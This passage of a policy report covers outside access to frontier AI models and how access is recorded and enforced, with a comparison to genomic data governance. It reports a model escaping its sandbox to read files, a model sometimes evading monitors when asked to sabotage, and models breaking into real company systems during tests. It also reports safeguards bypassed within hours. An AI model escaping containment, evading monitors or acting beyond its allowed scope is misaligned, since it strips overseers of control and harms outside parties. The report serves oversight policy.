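| Anthropic's team plan for scientists | Lead scientists at academic or non-profit institutions, who can add their laboratory's researchers | A year of free standard subscriptions, or premium ones for $15 a month |
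| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months |
| Google's Gemini Academic Program | Academic researchers, including PhD students, in supported countries | API credits and higher rate limits |

None of these programmes offers access before release. Anthropic reserves non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", according to its AI for Science help page. Google came closest when it let researchers apply for early API access to Deep Think, a reasoning mode, as IT Brief UK reported. But subscribers to Google's most expensive app plan already had Deep Think, and businesses could also apply for API access.

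Some researchers used to get more access. Anthropic gave Claude to selected safety researchers from 2022, before it went on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. One commenter on Nardo's post recalled that outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4 just by asking in a chat message.

The grants are small compared with what cyber defenders received. An equal share of Glasswing's credits would have been worth up to $500,000, ten times Anthropic's maximum for a science project and 500 times OpenAI's maximum grant. OpenAI also reviews applications only once a quarter and takes another four to six weeks to pay, so an applicant who just misses a review could wait over four months, longer than two 49-day release cycles. The delay mostly hurts researchers who need the subsidy, because those with their own money can buy access immediately.

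Biologists have a better route to restricted models than AI safety researchers do. Anthropic admits vetted life scientists to Mythos, and since September OpenAI has offered GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic listed no equivalent programme for AI safety when it launched Mythos 5.1. A commenter on Nardo's post knew of no scheme for lifting the restrictions on AI research, and according to another comment, the evaluator Apollo Research had no version of Fable without them. Vetting safety researchers would be practical because many of them work for a fairly small number of well-known organisations.

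### An independent programme and safe harbours

Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and concluded that companies act as gatekeepers who can favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. Their report recommends that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent body. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the GPT-3 era, similarly suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to allow.

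The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request data from large online platforms to study systemic risks, and two research groups have used it to ask Microsoft for data on its Copilot assistant. An independent body that chooses researchers to study AI models would need a comparable law or the developers' consent to give them access.

Researchers also need protection when their work looks like misuse. Someone testing whether a model will help with a crime has to ask it to do so, and the developer's automated systems may close the account in response. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Harrington and Vermeulen found that existing safe harbours might not stop legal risks from discouraging research, and called for broader protection and faster appeals.

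The developers' programmes don't fill this gap. Anthropic applies its normal usage policy to AI for Science participants even when they are trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI tells safety researchers to appeal through its help centre if they believe it suspended them by mistake. The EU code's ban on retaliation is stronger, but it protects only evaluators who follow the code's rules.

A safe harbour would put little burden on developers, since it doesn't require them to share an unreleased model. The main difficulty is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. Developers could largely solve this by asking researchers to register risky studies in advance, though an independent body should handle the registrations if the developer might object to the findings.

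### Objections to wider access

Each additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One commenter on Nardo's post argued that giving access to a group one-fifth the size of a company's own staff might not raise the risk much. That is plausible if the outsiders work on the developer's servers under the same controls as staff, but less so if they rely on a small non-profit's security.

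Special access also takes staff time. Anthropic says it can't offer unreleased models through a free, high-volume programme. This is a fair reason to refuse thousands of applicants, but a weaker one to refuse a few safety organisations that are willing to pay. Nardo notes that access for three to five of them might provide most of the benefit.

Competitors may pose as researchers to copy a model's abilities, and Anthropic warns that large copying operations use thousands of fake accounts. Checking applicants' institutions would stop most fake accounts, but not a real academic who passes results to a rival. Usage limits would help prevent copying, but they would also hinder researchers who want to use the model as a tool.

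One commenter welcomed closing off the best models to the public as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organisations should have access. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still uses its top model for its own AI research, so restricting everyone else increases its power. Howard has the better argument, because limits on customers don't stop Anthropic from building its next model. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly strict access policies could centralise power or stifle critical research, and that the damage could be hard to reverse.

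### Nardo's search for remedies

In a July 2 follow-up, *I can't think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access*, Nardo worried mainly that most remedies wouldn't last. Nardo's preferred option was for outside groups to make their case directly to company employees, although managers could overrule sympathetic staff. Nardo also wanted each company to adopt a written policy on outside access, so that it couldn't change its terms silently. Outsiders could also buy a data centre and rent it to a developer in exchange for access, which would give them lasting bargaining power but cost a great deal.

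Another idea, from Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, was for developers to treat some outsiders almost as employees. Greenblatt once worked as a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access for an experiment with Claude 3 Opus. Greenblatt argued that outsiders with this access would face fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Critics replied that researchers who hope to keep such access may hesitate to criticise the company.

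Senior employees at AI companies told Nardo that outside groups should improve their security before asking for access. Nardo doubted this would work, because the main obstacle keeps changing. Perfect security would not have got a research group into Glasswing in April, and by late June nationality mattered too.

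## How access is recorded and rules are enforced

A research group that wants early access can argue its case better if it knows who already has it and on what terms. A complete record would include who had which version of the model, on which dates, how deep the access was, who paid, and whether the recipient could publish freely. Outsiders usually have to piece this together from developers' system cards, partner lists and launch announcements, and from evaluators' published reports.

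### What developers and evaluators disclose

Anthropic disclosed more than the names of the testers for Claude Fable 5. SC Media reported that one of them, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get a model to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. That model was Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, so the result did not strictly apply to the product Anthropic launched. The UK AI Security Institute tested the final version and got around the safeguards within a few hours for single requests and after about two days for malicious tasks with several steps. A record that both organisations had "tested Fable 5" would not have shown that they tested different versions.

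Anthropic is vaguer about some other recipients. In the summary of its June system card, it identifies the users of Mythos 5 only as "trusted partners", beginning with Glasswing's members. In the summary of the September card, it reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency", but didn't name the partner there, so readers don't know whom to ask for an independent account.

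*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, names the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers of the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a "limited set of organisations" could use Astra a few days before paying ChatGPT users. One early tester, the legal software company Harvey, is known because OpenAI quoted its praise in the launch announcement. Testimonials are a poor record of early access, since a developer has little reason to quote a tester who disliked the model.

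Partner lists are also incomplete. Anthropic left about 40 of Glasswing's first members unnamed, and OpenAI gave only the number of customers in its June preview of GPT-5.6.

Evaluators sometimes provide missing details about their access. METR disclosed that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. In its report on GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI had to approve the text, and that this was not true of any other report on its website. The same condition applied again to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which readers know only because METR chose to disclose it in both reports.

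Developers could publish access records in documents they already produce. Anthropic, for example, corrects its system cards after publication, and amended the Fable 5 card after misdescribing how it had graded one benchmark. It could also add who had early access, when and on what terms, once those details were no longer sensitive. Other organisations have started to check the cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's to assess how transparent and verifiable they are.

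### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer can also have privileged access to the test that outsiders use to judge its models. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Many people believed that AI companies could not see the questions. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported.

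Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 announcement but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return until January 2025. By then, one of Epoch AI's contractors had complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the connection. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.

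The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI admitted that it had not done this systematically, and its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

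OpenAI denied that its access had improved the score. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called bruce quotes an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the company downloaded the problems long after it had frozen o3's training data. The employee added that OpenAI looked at the results only after picking the final version of the model. Epoch AI's lead mathematician on the project believed the score was accurate but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it without an independent test. The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

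Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to compare many versions of a model and keep the best, so it matters when OpenAI first ran the test. Outsiders had no record of that date and had to rely on the employee's account.

Testing a model on the 50 reserved problems could reveal a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually get between about 7 and 18 of the 50 right. A model that can solve only 5% would get two or three right, so a claimed score of 25% would be obviously wrong. But a model that can solve 20% would get about 10 right, which is well within the normal range for a 25% model.

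Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI kept this access, but readers can now take it into account. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned questions, which may have made mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update addressing errors in 42% of the problems.

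Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer set of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page about these problems, it commits to grant access uniformly and to give no one exclusive access. This is a much better rule, because any company that Epoch AI turned away could point to a public promise. It still favours companies that can afford the fee.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

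Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user submits a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. Developers can also enter unreleased models under false names, which gives them early feedback from the public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had tested ten. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories in the period it observed, January to March 2025.

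A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If each score has a typical error of 10 points and a developer enters 27 identical copies of one model, the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. If the variants differ, the developer gains more, because it also learns which one voters prefer.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their estimates of the gain from simulated private testing are less reliable, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

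Private tests also gave companies data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which builds competing models. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear to voters unusually rarely. When Cohere asked the organisers about this in November 2024, it learned that some providers were testing several variants in private.

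Arena rejected much of the criticism. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It calculated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. It also noted that the two identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

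New votes do remove the lucky part of a score, as Arena said, but they don't remove the benefit of choosing the variant voters like most or take back the data a company has collected. Arena's point about overlapping margins of error also supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that can discard the lower of two equally valid scores will gain from random error. In its first response, Arena said only that it publishes the score of the model a company releases. Willison complained that this avoided the question of unpublished scores.

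The version of Llama 4 that Meta put on Arena's leaderboard was customised to please voters. Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (Willison, 2025), and promised to update its policy.

By April 2026, Arena had stricter written rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out terms for companies that want a score before their public release:

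- The company must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.
- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.
- Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the company breaks these terms, until it can test the model again.

Arena also lists retired models publicly and marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. But it did not adopt the researchers' two main proposals for private tests, which were to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. Outsiders can now tell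 that a score came partly from private testing, but they cannot tell how many other scores the company left unpublished.

### Which breaches each tool can catch

Developers that host their own models can screen applicants, monitor how people use the model and cut off those who break the rules, but each of these measures has gaps.

| Tool | What it can detect or stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
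| Identity checks | Invented companies and people using false names | Approved users who later misuse the model |
| Named accounts | Which account sent a harmful request | Who was typing, if colleagues share a login |
| Usage logs | Forbidden requests and sudden changes in volume | What a user does with an answer after copying it |
| Limits on purpose | Requests plainly unrelated to the approved work | A forbidden aim that needs the same requests as a permitted one |
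| Automatic expiry | Use after the access window closes | Any misuse during the window |
| Suspension | Further use by a known offender | Offenders nobody has identified, and answers they have already saved |
| Contract claims | Disclosure by a partner that the developer can identify | People who never signed the contract |
| Export controls | Access by users in a forbidden country or group | Misuse by permitted users, and false claims of nationality |

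Usage logs are the main tool for detecting and investigating misuse. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they opened and what operations they ran. For its Mythos models, Anthropic by default requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. That should be long enough to spot a burst of suspicious requests, but if a leak is discovered two months later, the prompts needed to explain it may be gone.

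Anthropic makes an exception for eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program that already have "zero data retention", which they can keep for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is preparing a system that will automatically monitor prompts and responses stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Storing them there protects confidential code, but it leaves the evidence with the organisation that investigators might suspect. Access to a version with reduced safeguards is a good reason to insist on some record that the customer can't alter.

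Evaluators are harder to monitor because the EU code protects their inputs and outputs, and that protection could also hide what a dishonest evaluator is doing. A developer could reasonably record the account, time and volume of requests without keeping the content of those requests. Unusual activity would then give the developer grounds to ask the evaluator for an explanation.

Monitoring also has to catch models that misbehave without the user's knowledge. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, however, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

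Limits on what a model may be used for are difficult to check from logs alone. A security firm asking for an exploit against a client's server sends much the same request as a criminal targeting that server. Anthropic can check for permission when a firm applies to its highest cyber tier, but it is much harder to confirm for each request that the target's owner has agreed.

Automatic expiry takes little effort and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, so it should be standard for every short-term grant. Suspension, which NIH uses for its genomics databases, is a weak penalty for someone who already has what they wanted. A contract claim could cost the offender more, but the developer has to show who broke the agreement and what loss this caused. Governments can punish export-control violations even when the developer would rather keep the matter quiet. The June directive against Anthropic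 showed that export controls can also be too broad, since the company had to cut off permitted users along with everyone else.

### The Mythos leak

A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, with help from a member who worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor.

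The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it kept using the model and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

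If the reports are accurate, an identity check on the contractor would have helped little, because the person did work for an Anthropic supplier. Separate credentials for each model could have stopped the group, since knowing where the model was would not have been enough to use it. Anthropic might have caught the group by checking its usage logs for accounts that used Mythos but were not on the list of approved partners. A contract might bind the contractor but not the other members of the chat, although laws against unauthorised computer access might apply to them.

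David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak in the nine weeks before Fable 5 launched would be about 58% with 5,000 people and about 3% with 200. Limiting the number of users at each organisation, as Anthropic now does for its higher cyber tiers, may therefore be more useful than limiting the number of organisations.

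Lindner also inferred that if a random online group could get the model, China must already have had it. That is possible, but the group's success is weak evidence for it because a member had inside access.

Information about Mythos had leaked even earlier, when Fortune learned of the model from a database that Anthropic had left public through a security lapse. Such a leak doesn't let anyone use the model, but competitors and investors can learn from it what is coming.

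### The breaches at Irregular

Outside testers can also cause harm without leaking anything. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests run by one supplier, Irregular. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding that left the test systems connected to the internet, even though its models' instructions described a simulation.

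Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July, about two months after they happened. The four companies then disclosed them separately over seven weeks, and Google confirmed its part only in September. Constantin argues that this was mainly a failure of supplier management, since four apparently independent incidents had one cause. That seems right, though the models also had to be capable enough to turn a configuration mistake into real break-ins.

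Logs can reveal a breach only if somebody reads them and tells the people affected. Contracts for testing AI models could copy NIH's 24-hour deadline for reporting breaches and require the supplier to warn all its clients at once, so that no developer waits to see what the others admit.

### Trading on early information

Knowing about an unreleased model can be worth money on the stock market. A tester who knew about Mythos before news of it leaked in March could have profited by shorting the security companies whose shares then fell.

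US insider-trading law can apply to anyone who trades on important confidential information in breach of a duty of trust, and a confidentiality agreement can create that duty. People with early access to Anthropic's models probably had this duty before the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. But the listing gave them an obvious new share to trade and made information such as a launch date or a bad test result more sensitive.

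A listed company in the US also has to follow Regulation FD, which bars it from giving important information to selected investors before the public gets it. The rule allows disclosure to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. This gives Anthropic a stronger reason to get written agreements from early-access partners that also own its shares. Amazon and Google are both investors and partners, so they need to keep the staff who test models separate from those who make investment decisions.

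### When the developer is at fault

Most of these tools let developers police users of their models. Evaluators and partners have much weaker protection when a developer treats them unfairly. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern within the institute and the British government.

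The institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards three months earlier, but that doesn't prove the refusal was retaliation. A developer may turn down a tester because of security, timing or legal restrictions. Whatever the reason, an evaluator in this position can complain but can't force the developer to grant access.

An evaluator can appeal to the EU code's ban on retaliation if the developer has signed the code and the evaluator has followed the code's conditions. The EU's AI Office could then ask the developer to explain itself. But proving a motive would be difficult, because a developer can nearly always cite a lack of staff time. An evaluator that depends on early access for its work may also decide complaining is too risky.

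A contract could protect evaluators from retaliation without anyone having to prove the developer's motive. The developer could promise access to its next three major models and agree to end it early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. At 49 days between releases, that would cover about five months. An evaluator could publish a critical report on one model without immediately losing access to the next. If the developer cut off access anyway, an arbitrator would only have to decide whether a listed reason applied.

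A developer is generally free to give a favoured partner early access unless its contracts with other companies promise them equal treatment. Competition authorities can act when a dominant company unfairly shuts out rivals, but their investigations often take years, and an early-access advantage may last only weeks. A public promise of equal access, like the one Epoch AI made for its checking programs, would be quicker to enforce if outsiders could also see who had received access and when.

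People with a personal or commercial interest have exposed many of the hidden privileges. A contractor drew attention to OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, and a competitor investigated Chatbot Arena. Confidentiality agreements should therefore let testers and partners report hidden privileges to a regulator or an independent auditor, even when they can't publish the details.

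## Where the comparison with genomic data holds and where it fails

Jorge Contreras developed latency analysis for genomics but expected it to be useful elsewhere. In *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons*, he also applied it to the rules that make publishers open up scientific papers. Washington University in St. Louis suggested that climate science could also learn from the genome researchers' experience. In all three fields, people mostly argue about when research should become public. With frontier models, there is also the question of whether the public should get the full version at all.

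### Shared problems

Genome centres and AI developers both spend heavily to produce something that competitors can exploit as soon as they get it. Joly and colleagues suggest that rewarding data producers may serve everyone, because the best scientists might otherwise avoid the field or refuse to share. AI companies can make the same argument about the cost of training a model. Their rough equivalent of being scooped is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains a cheaper one on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times.

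In both fields, members get a head start while outsiders wait. UK Biobank limited members' exclusive access to nine months, so outsiders had some idea of how long they would wait. But Executive Order 14409 doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model to themselves.

The rules are also easy to break, and the people in charge may not notice. UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own systems. A few of them accidentally published parts of it with their analysis code, according to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service*. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that this happened dozens of times. The online group that got into Claude Mythos Preview reportedly still had access two weeks later. But a developer is more likely to catch misuse, because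 every request passes through its servers, whereas a biobank can't see what happens on a researcher's laptop.

### Public funders and private owners

NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on daily release because they paid for most of the sequencing. AI companies pay for their own models, so governments can't simply attach conditions to a grant. The order published by the White House makes the government's early access subject to confidentiality and intellectual property requirements.

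Celera is a closer match for an AI company than the public genome centres are, because it paid for its own sequencing and wasn't bound by the Bermuda Principles. Funders have limited power elsewhere in biology too. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering, which are central to US biosafety policy, apply only to institutions that accept its grants.

Governments have other ways to influence AI companies, including legislation, export controls and their own spending. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If the government paid for that access, it could write terms into the contract, much as NIH did with its grants. But it would have far less leverage than if it had funded the model's development, because the developer could turn the contract down.

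### Copied data, hosted models and open weights

After the UK Biobank breach in April, the British minister Ian Murray said in his *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) that Alibaba had removed three listings that appeared to offer participants' data and didn't believe anyone had bought them. DW reported that UK Biobank suspended the three institutions it had identified as the source. Removing the listings and suspending the institutions could not guarantee that every copy of the data was gone.

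Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer within hours. A developer that hosts its model can cut off further use, but it can't take back an exploit that a user has saved or a rival model trained on the hosted model's answers.

Open weights are like data in that anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. They also limit how long it is worth withholding a hosted model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that gap also held for hacking, attackers could have an open model as good as a restricted one about four months later.

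The gap can be longer. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then seven months old. The index also measures general ability, so a developer deciding how long to restrict a model should look at how capable open models are in the specific area that makes it dangerous.

### Delays that protect credit and delays that prevent harm

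Joly and colleagues explain that genomic projects adopt publication embargoes to reward data producers rather than protect patients' privacy. Governments and developers delay AI models mainly to prevent misuse, although commercial motives can play a part.

Genomic data producers and AI developers tend to want opposite things. Many geneticists asked for longer delays before data release, to give them time to publish. Some in the AI industry wanted the government's early-access window to last 14 days instead of 90, because a later launch means later sales. Genomics funders mainly had to stop producers from holding on to data for too long, whereas a government worried about a model has to get its developer to wait.

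Embargoes on genomic data and safety delays for AI models should also end differently. A data producer has largely had its reward once its first paper is out, so an embargo can naturally end with that paper or on a fixed date. A model that can write exploits will still be able to after a month's delay, so the delay helps only if people use it to patch software or improve safeguards. When a safety delay ends should therefore depend partly on that work. It still needs a maximum length, or a developer could cite safety to keep favoured customers ahead indefinitely.

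A scientist can also waive an embargo, as one data producer in NIH's list of violations did, because the scientist bears the loss. But if a developer waives a safety delay, other people bear much of the risk.

One set of rules in genomics exists mainly to prevent harm. NIH's data access committees vet requests for data to protect DNA donors, and they keep doing so long after any embargo has ended. This makes them a better precedent for restricted AI models than the embargoes.

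### Findings that are needed before release

A genomics embargo begins when data are released and limits what users may publish. It delays some results by a few months, but they are usually still useful. By contrast, an evaluator's finding that a model's safeguards don't work is far more useful before launch than after millions of people have started using the model.

Embargoes in genomics let geneticists publish first as a reward for years of work. A similar embargo for AI models would also create a conflict of interest, because the developer would be the first to publish on the safety of its own product.

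Disclosure practice in software security is a better guide. Researchers who find a flaw customarily warn the software's vendor at once but wait 90 days to publish. Evaluators could likewise report a dangerous ability at once to the people who can act on it, and hold back only the details that would help an attacker. The developer would still get a warning, but it couldn't use an embargo to hide the evaluator's overall conclusion.

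### The arithmetic of delay

A twelve-month embargo is about seven times as long as the 49-day gap between model releases (365 ÷ 49 = 7.4). The nine-month embargoes in genomics are between five and six times as long as that gap, and NIH's six-month limit is between three and four times as long. The 30-day government window is about three-fifths of the gap.

These figures depend on what counts as a release. In the blog post *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 23 flagship models from seven major labs in the first half of 2026, roughly one every eight days. The investor Tunguz counted only large improvements in the best score on another index and found a median gap of about 3.5 months between them.

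| What counts as a release | Typical gap | 30-day window | Twelve-month embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagship model from seven major labs | About 8 days | Nearly 4 gaps | About 46 gaps |
| A new leading model | About 49 days | 0.6 of a gap | About 7 gaps |
| A large improvement in the best score | About 3.5 months | 0.3 of a gap | Between 3 and 4 gaps |

The 49-day figure is the most useful for a customer who wants the best model available. For safety testing, the 3.5-month figure may be more relevant, because a large improvement is more likely to bring new dangers. A month of testing for each large improvement would be much less burdensome than a month for every release. But a twelve-month embargo would be too long on any of the three measures.

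Waiting also hurts AI researchers more than it hurts geneticists. A DNA sequence is still accurate a year later, but by then several models will have surpassed the one an AI researcher studied. The findings may still help explain how such models fail, but they will come too late for most decisions about that model.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biologists have proposed rules that resemble AI access programmes much more closely than the genomics embargoes do. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposes that governments and funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data because of what AI models could learn from it. After the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development, and the proposal builds on that call.

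*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
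| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more transmissible, severe or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms | Advance screening of users, and the strictest monitoring |

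Some AI developers already leave viral data out of training. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But when some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it got better at predicting the viruses' sequences and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

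Leaving data out therefore offers little protection if someone else can download the data and add them back. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but not through anonymous, untraceable downloads (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Her main concern was specialised biology models, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to a secure environment that holds the data instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data would also stay there. This is in effect hosted access for data, since the provider can record what users do and cut them off, which UK Biobank couldn't do once researchers had their own copies. UK Biobank is also moving toward this, with an automated system to check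 what leaves its platform.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to every scientist, not just those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Both ideas would suit AI models well, but Executive Order 14409 offers developers neither a guaranteed deadline nor a neutral appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that NIH's committees can take months, although the quick approvals for the GAIN data show that vetting doesn't have to be slow.

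The proposal has some weaknesses. It covers only new data, so existing public data would stay public. Its higher levels are also based on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generally learn enough from sequences.

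Officials would lift the proposed controls on a pathogen's data during a major outbreak, but they might not act fast enough. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that generally favours the controls, notes that scientists shared the first coronavirus genome on January 10, 2020, and were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Cyber defenders can face the same problem, since they most need a powerful hacking model when the case for restricting it is also strongest. Any emergency exception should therefore state in advance who qualifies and who can approve it within days.

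The levels were still a proposal in September, when *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviewed the field. A related proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would base access to AI tools on each tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. The data levels determine who may use data and under what controls, but not who gets it first, so they are a better guide to vetting users than to setting the length of a head start.

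### Which genomics rules would work for AI models

Rules for vetting users and keeping records transfer best from genomic data to AI models, because they work much the same way for both. The rules that transfer worst are those that reward producers with time or the right to publish first.

| Genomics rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting, signed agreements and regular renewal (dbGaP) | Transferable | They exist to prevent harm and can continue for as long as the danger does |
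| Standard contract clauses | Transferable | They save time, which is scarcest just before a launch |
| Published figures on approvals and violations (NIH) | Transferable | They show how the rules work without naming users or revealing secrets |
| A final date after which a restriction ends (cancer consortium) | Transferable with changes | Outsiders need a date to plan around, but it should be weeks or months away, with a narrow exception for serious danger |
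| An embargo that ends at the first of several events (cancer consortium) | Transferable with changes | A safety delay should end when safeguards or patches are ready, not when the producer publishes |
| A public project plan at the start (Fort Lauderdale) | Transferable with changes | Evaluators need notice to prepare, but launch plans are commercially sensitive |
| Exclusive access for paying members (UK Biobank) | Transferable with changes | It can suit ordinary product previews, but payment shouldn't decide who gets access for safety or defence |
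| Suspension for breaking the rules (NIH) | Transferable with changes | A developer can cut off a hosted model at once, but needs other penalties for misuse of saved answers |
| Release terms attached to grants (Bermuda) | Unsuitable | Developers pay for their own models, so governments need laws or contracts |
| Daily release to everyone (Bermuda) | Unsuitable | Nobody can recall dangerous weights once people have copied them |
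| Publication embargoes of nine or twelve months | Unsuitable | They would outlast several models and hold back findings that people need before launch |
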